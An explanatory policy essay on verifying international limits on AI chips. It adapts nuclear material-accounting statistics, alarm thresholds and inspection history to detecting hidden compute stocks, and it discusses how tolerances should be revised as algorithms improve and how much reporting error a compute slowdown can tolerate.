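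Location checks could help inspectors keep track of the chips they know about. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET assessed five kinds of check and found that only physical inspection and timing a chip's replies to signals were secure and reliable enough for export enforcement. Aguirre also suggests the timing method. Tavenner reports that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method did, though CSET still recommends inspections for following up leads. A chip can't reply if its owner has disconnected it, so inspectors would learn that it was missing but not where to look.

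*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, for instance by installing special verification hardware. Monitoring declared chips this way would free inspectors to concentrate on undeclared sites, but the hardware can't monitor a site where nobody has installed it.

Informants, such as technicians, electricians, or employees of the chip seller, could expose a site that looks ordinary from outside. Rewards and protection would encourage them to come forward. However, small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records, so this method also works less well as facilities shrink.

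Intelligence services may already see more than researchers who rely on public sources. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert. Epoch AI notes that in the Supermicro case, the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the alleged front company long before the allegations became public. A government that combined its secret sources with inspectors' records might therefore be able to detect a hidden stock well below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

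The smuggling record is a reason for caution, because the same government had trackers, trade data and tips from industry, and hundreds of thousands of chips probably still got through. A state may also be reluctant to accuse another state in public if doing so would reveal a secret source. The agreement's other parties would find it hard to rely on a low floor that only one intelligence service knows about.

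Astral Codex Ten reports that the *AI 2040* team expects the combination of such methods to let inspectors track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The team's separate median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a Chinese covert project is for the stock before any later detection, according to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. Inspectors might find much of that stock after the agreement starts, but they would have to find more than 90 percent of it to bring it below 130,000 H100-equivalents.

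A hidden stock also shrinks as its chips wear out. Whether this makes it less dangerous depends on how fast algorithms improve. If a share f of the chips fails each year and algorithms become g times as efficient, the stock's effective size after t years is

H(t) = H₀ × ((1 − f) × g)ᵗ

where H₀ is the number of chips at the start. Suppose 20 percent of the chips fail each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The stock becomes less capable over time only if g is below 1.25. If research restrictions held g to 1.1, a stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have the effective size of about 53,000 after five years. With threefold yearly gains, only 33,000 chips would still work by then, but they could do what 8 million could have done at the start.

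## Setting and revising a working tolerance

Inspectors can measure only a shortfall, which is the difference between the number of chips a country should have according to the records and the number inspectors can find. Some of the shortfall may be a violation and some may be bad bookkeeping, so inspectors can't compare it directly with a dangerous quantity of hidden chips. The parties therefore have to agree on how large a shortfall raises an alarm, what happens after an alarm, and when to change the alarm threshold.

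### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA calls the shortfall at a nuclear plant "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the inventory at the start of the period, X is what arrived, Y is what left, and PE is what the staff measure at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and measures 107 kg at the end, its MUF is 3 kg.

For countable items such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For powders and liquids, some MUF is normal, and it can be negative. Analysts therefore combine all the measurement uncertainties into one standard deviation, σ, and usually raise an alarm when MUF exceeds two or three times σ.

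With such a test, inspectors can raise an alarm when nothing is missing, or fail to raise one when something is. A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but makes inspectors more likely to miss a real discrepancy. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm at around 1 percent, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate.

At a large plant, this test can miss a lot of missing material. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, discusses Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. One significant quantity, 8 kg, is about 0.1 percent of the plutonium passing through the plant in a year, while the measurement error is about 1 percent. Limiting false alarms to 5 percent requires an alarm threshold of 1.645σ, and a loss must be at least twice that, 3.29σ, to have a 95 percent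 chance of detection. Marvin Miller of MIT calculated that the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Cochran estimated that a state with a large plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection.

### The same test for chips

Suppose the dangerous quantity for one country is 10,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors can estimate the country's total with a standard error of 3,000. If the country is hiding nothing and the errors follow a bell curve, the measured shortfall will exceed 4,900 in 5 percent of counts and 7,000 in 1 percent. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 4,900, they would have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 H100-equivalents were missing. Raising the threshold to 7,000 would lead to fewer false accusations, but inspectors would miss the violation 16 percent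 of the time.

In the table, the false alarm rate is fixed at 1 percent and the accuracy of the count varies. The shares are for a stock of 14 million, the figure used earlier for the United States.

| Standard error of the count | Share of the stock | Alarm level | Chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 2,300 | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.02% | 7,000 | 84% |
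| 5,000 | 0.04% | 11,600 | 37% |
| 14,000 | 0.1% | 32,600 | 5% |
| 140,000 | 1% | 326,000 | 1.2% |

An error of 1 percent in the American stock is 14 times the dangerous quantity, so inspectors would detect the violation hardly more often than they would accuse an honest government. China's stock of 1.12 million is much smaller, but 1 percent of it is 11,200, which is still more than the dangerous quantity. To get a 95 percent chance of detection with 5 percent false alarms, inspectors would need a standard error of about 3,040, which is 0.27 percent of the Chinese stock and 0.02 percent of the American one.

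This accuracy may be achievable because chips can be counted individually. Suppose record-keepers miss half a percent of the 14 million chips and count another half a percent twice, at random. Those mistakes nearly cancel out, leaving a standard error of only about 370 chips. Systematic errors are a bigger problem because they push the total in one direction, and inspectors can't reduce them by counting again. A company might leave out a whole product line, or owners might report chips as destroyed and then sell them. If owners retire 5 percent of the stock each year and 1 percent of the destruction certificates are false, 7,000 usable chips drop out of the records each year.

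Inspectors can also test a declaration without looking at every chip. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of declared items, D is the number of fakes the inspectors want to detect, and β is the risk they accept of missing all of them. If a state declared 1.12 million chips and 10,000 were fake, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake by checking 258 chips at random. If only 130 were fake, they would have to check about 19,700 for the same chance. The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every fake they examine, and it can't reveal chips the state never declared.

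False alarms add up when inspectors test often. With monthly counts in 20 countries, a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces two or three false alarms a year, and a 5 percent rate produces 12. Automatic monitors run far more tests than that. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that uses a chip's electric current to check whether the chip is doing its declared work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a single monitor running continuously would raise about a thousand false alarms a year.

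### Adequate verification

Arms-control negotiators can't determine from statistics alone how much risk of a missed violation is acceptable. They usually rely on a standard called adequate or effective verification. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes a well-known version from Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines "adequacy" in almost the same way. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that no other standard could keep a verification system workable.

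By this standard, inspectors have to find a dangerous quantity of hidden chips while governments can still respond, but they don't have to find every chip. A count that detects 84 percent of violations within a week may therefore be adequate, while one that detects 99 percent a year later may not be. Another test in the Foreign Service Journal (2009) is whether the other parties have remedies that can reverse the damage in time. For AI they may not, because nobody can recall a model that a violator has copied.

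Critics thought the standard made it too easy to excuse cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* objected to the assumption that small Soviet violations were irrelevant, and argued that many violations, including the development of the SS-25 missile, had been militarily significant. SIPRI observed that arguments about verification are very often substitutes for deeper disagreements about military doctrine. Whether people could accept some cheating depended on how much they thought a marginal advantage mattered between two heavily armed states. The same division is likely over AI. A government that thinks a lead of a few months could become permanent will consider almost any tolerance too high.

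### The 1963 dispute over inspections

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The Soviets had reason to resist because inspectors could also spy.

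Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The difference between seven and three inspections would have resolved little of the technical uncertainty. If there were 70 ambiguous tremors a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, seven random inspections would cover 10% of them and three would cover about 4%. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but most would still go unvisited in either case. The value of the inspections depended on how much a small risk of exposure would deter a violator, which no instrument could measure.

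The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

American officials later looked for limits that didn't need inspectors. By 1965, some had concluded that they could adequately verify limits on missile launchers without visiting Soviet territory, according to a declassified history from the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency. Baker notes that under some later treaties each side simply watched the other's weapons by satellite. Negotiators on AI could similarly limit only large data centers, which are visible from above. This would leave out small hidden stocks for the same reason the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

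### From an alarm to a response

The alarm level, A, has to satisfy two conditions. It must be high enough to spare honest states and low enough to detect a dangerous quantity, Q. For 5 percent false alarms and 95 percent detection, that means

1.645σ ≤ A ≤ Q − 1.645σ

When Q is 10,000 and σ is 3,000, the alarm level has to be between about 4,935 and 5,065, so negotiators have almost no choice. When σ is 1,000, they can choose any level from 1,645 to 8,355. A lower level protects better against a violator with better algorithms than expected, or against two states that combine their hidden chips, while a higher level saves inspectors work and spares governments some embarrassment.

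A single alarm level with a severe penalty would make everyone reluctant to raise the alarm. A better approach starts with a mild response and increases the pressure as the shortfall grows. The table shows one possible set of steps for a standard error of 1,000.

| Measured shortfall | Response | Chance that an honest state reaches it through random error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2,500 | The government has two weeks to explain and must open its shipping and disposal records | 0.6% per count |
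| Above 5,000 | Inspectors visit sites of their choice within days | Less than one in a million |
| Above 10,000, or if the government refuses an inspection | Other parties suspend chip deliveries | Practically zero |

The last column covers only random errors. An honest government that had overlooked a product line could easily be short by 5,000, so it needs the first step as a chance to find its mistake.

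A nuclear case shows why the steps need deadlines. At a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Lyman explains that the plant's instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15 percent, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and more than two years passed before it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. In two years, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform more than 600 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

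Daley recommends that the parties to an AI agreement define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. Lyman would accept more false alarms, much as travelers accept strict airport screening. That makes sense for the first step, where a false alarm creates some paperwork for a government, but much less sense for suspending deliveries, which could wreck the agreement if the accused state were innocent.

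A violator could also take chips slowly enough to stay below the alarm level in every count. The IAEA starts each accounting period from the last physical inventory, so a loss in one period doesn't appear in the next period's MUF. Analysts therefore have to add up the results over several periods. With serial numbers, inspectors can keep counting a chip as missing until someone produces it or proves it was destroyed. A state that diverted 1,000 chips a month would then pass the first alarm level in the third month.

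### Who may change the number, and how often

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tolerance that is right on the day of signing will be three times too high a year later. If the parties revised it every two years, it would be nine times too high before each revision. If they revised it every quarter, it would never be more than about a third too high. They could avoid that remaining excess by setting each period's tolerance at the level that would be right at the end of the period.

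Frequent revision is practical only if the parties don't have to amend the treaty each time. When every party must consent, a state that is hiding chips can veto a lower tolerance. A technical body could act faster, but governments may not let it bind them, and the IAEA never lowered the nuclear values even though it was free to. Baker suggests starting with a limited system whose inspectors have flexible powers. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

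If the tolerance can be changed only by renegotiation, the old number stays in force during a deadlock, which favors whoever wants a high tolerance. With scheduled automatic reductions, the tolerance keeps falling unless the parties agree to stop it.

The next table shows a schedule in which the tolerance falls by a factor of three each year. The dangerous quantity starts at 10,000, and the tolerance, which is also the alarm level, is half that quantity. The standard error stays at 1,000.

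| Years after signing | Dangerous quantity | Tolerance | False alarms per count | Chance of detecting the dangerous quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Practically none | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 1,100 | 560 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 | 370 | 190 | 43% | 57% |
| 4 | 120 | 60 | 48% | 52% |

The schedule works for about a year. By the fourth year, inspectors would do almost as well by flipping a coin. In general, the time until the count becomes too inaccurate for 95 percent detection with 5 percent false alarms is

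t = ln(Q / 3.29σ) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Counting ten times as accurately would add 2.1 years to the schedule. Holding g to 1.1 through research restrictions would make it last almost 12 years instead of one. An automatic schedule therefore needs a clause for the day when the tolerance reaches the counting error. From then on, lowering the number further would only produce more false accusations, and the parties would have to rely on informants and on inspections that don't wait for an alarm.

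### A stable number or one that follows the evidence

A stable tolerance lets governments and companies plan how many inspectors to hire and how carefully to document the chips they scrap. If the tolerance falls, a state that can't explain 1,500 missing chips can comply in the first year and break the rules in the second without losing any more chips. Each revision also gives the parties another chance to argue as they did in 1963, and a government that wants to leave the agreement can complain that the others keep changing the rules.

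A stable rule is convenient, but improving algorithms can reduce the amount of compute that is dangerous. If that amount falls below the tolerance, honest states still bear the burden of inspections, while a violator can hide a dangerous amount without exceeding the tolerance. A leak of better methods could cause this within days, well before any scheduled review.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes a similar choice for rules that slow AI companies down. One option is a fixed cap, such as 10 percent of a company's compute for AI research. Another is a limit that applies only when a risk assessment or capability test triggers it. A middle option is to adjust the limit occasionally in response to events, without criteria set in advance. This middle option would work badly in a treaty, because each party would suspect the others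 of choosing evidence that favors their own interests.

The parties also have to decide which evidence can justify a revision. The IAEA couldn't meet its goal of detecting 8 kg, so for a time it used a relaxed goal based on what its instruments could realistically detect at each plant. By that method, the goal for a plant like Rokkasho would have been 246 kg. Lyman reports that the agency later dropped the relaxed goal, and suggests that dropping it may have helped to hide how poor its measurements were. For chips, the dangerous quantity should change only in response to evidence about what a violator can do. If inspectors can't count chips accurately enough to enforce that quantity, they should keep it and publish their actual chance of detecting a violation of that size.

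A schedule of reductions published at the signing would offer much of the benefit of both approaches. Companies would know years ahead what accuracy they needed, and the tolerance would fall roughly as fast as algorithms were expected to improve. A large majority of the parties could pause the reductions if tests showed that progress had stopped. After a leak, a technical body could make an emergency cut, which would lapse after a few months unless the parties confirmed it. A state hiding chips could not veto a scheduled reduction or force a pause on its own.

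### Why a slowdown can accept a larger error

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to slow AI companies that accepts much larger errors. Each company would log everything its chips do and sort the work into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, such as serving customers or safety research. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even then, but nobody has tested that figure under those conditions.

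In their example, a company that spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research cuts that to 20 percent. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They consider that delay too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to prepare a more durable agreement.

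If the 6 percent is a share of all of a company's compute, a company as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could misreport the use of 102,000 of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data center could prove that it had obeyed a ban on large training runs by showing that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation. But this company would have about 34 million unverified chip-hours in every two-week report, enough to hide more than 120 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which take about 280,000 chip-hours each.

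Under a slowdown, the same error does limited damage. A company with a 15 percent cap that hid another 6 percent would have 1.4 times the research compute it was allowed. By the formula based on Larsen's earlier estimate, in which the speed of research grows with compute to the power of 0.78, its research would go about 30 percent faster than agreed. It would still be 2.4 times slower than at 66 percent, compared with about 3.2 times slower under full compliance, so the other parties would keep most of the delay they had negotiated. Under a ban, one successful violation may be enough to produce the model that the ban was meant to prevent.

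The 6 percent also covers only chips that auditors know about. Between rival states, undeclared chips would add their own error to it.

A stricter slowdown can tolerate less error. If a company's research compute is capped at 5 percent, a hidden 6 percent would more than double it. At a cap of 1 percent, the same hidden 6 percent would multiply research compute by seven, and research would go about 4.6 times faster than agreed.
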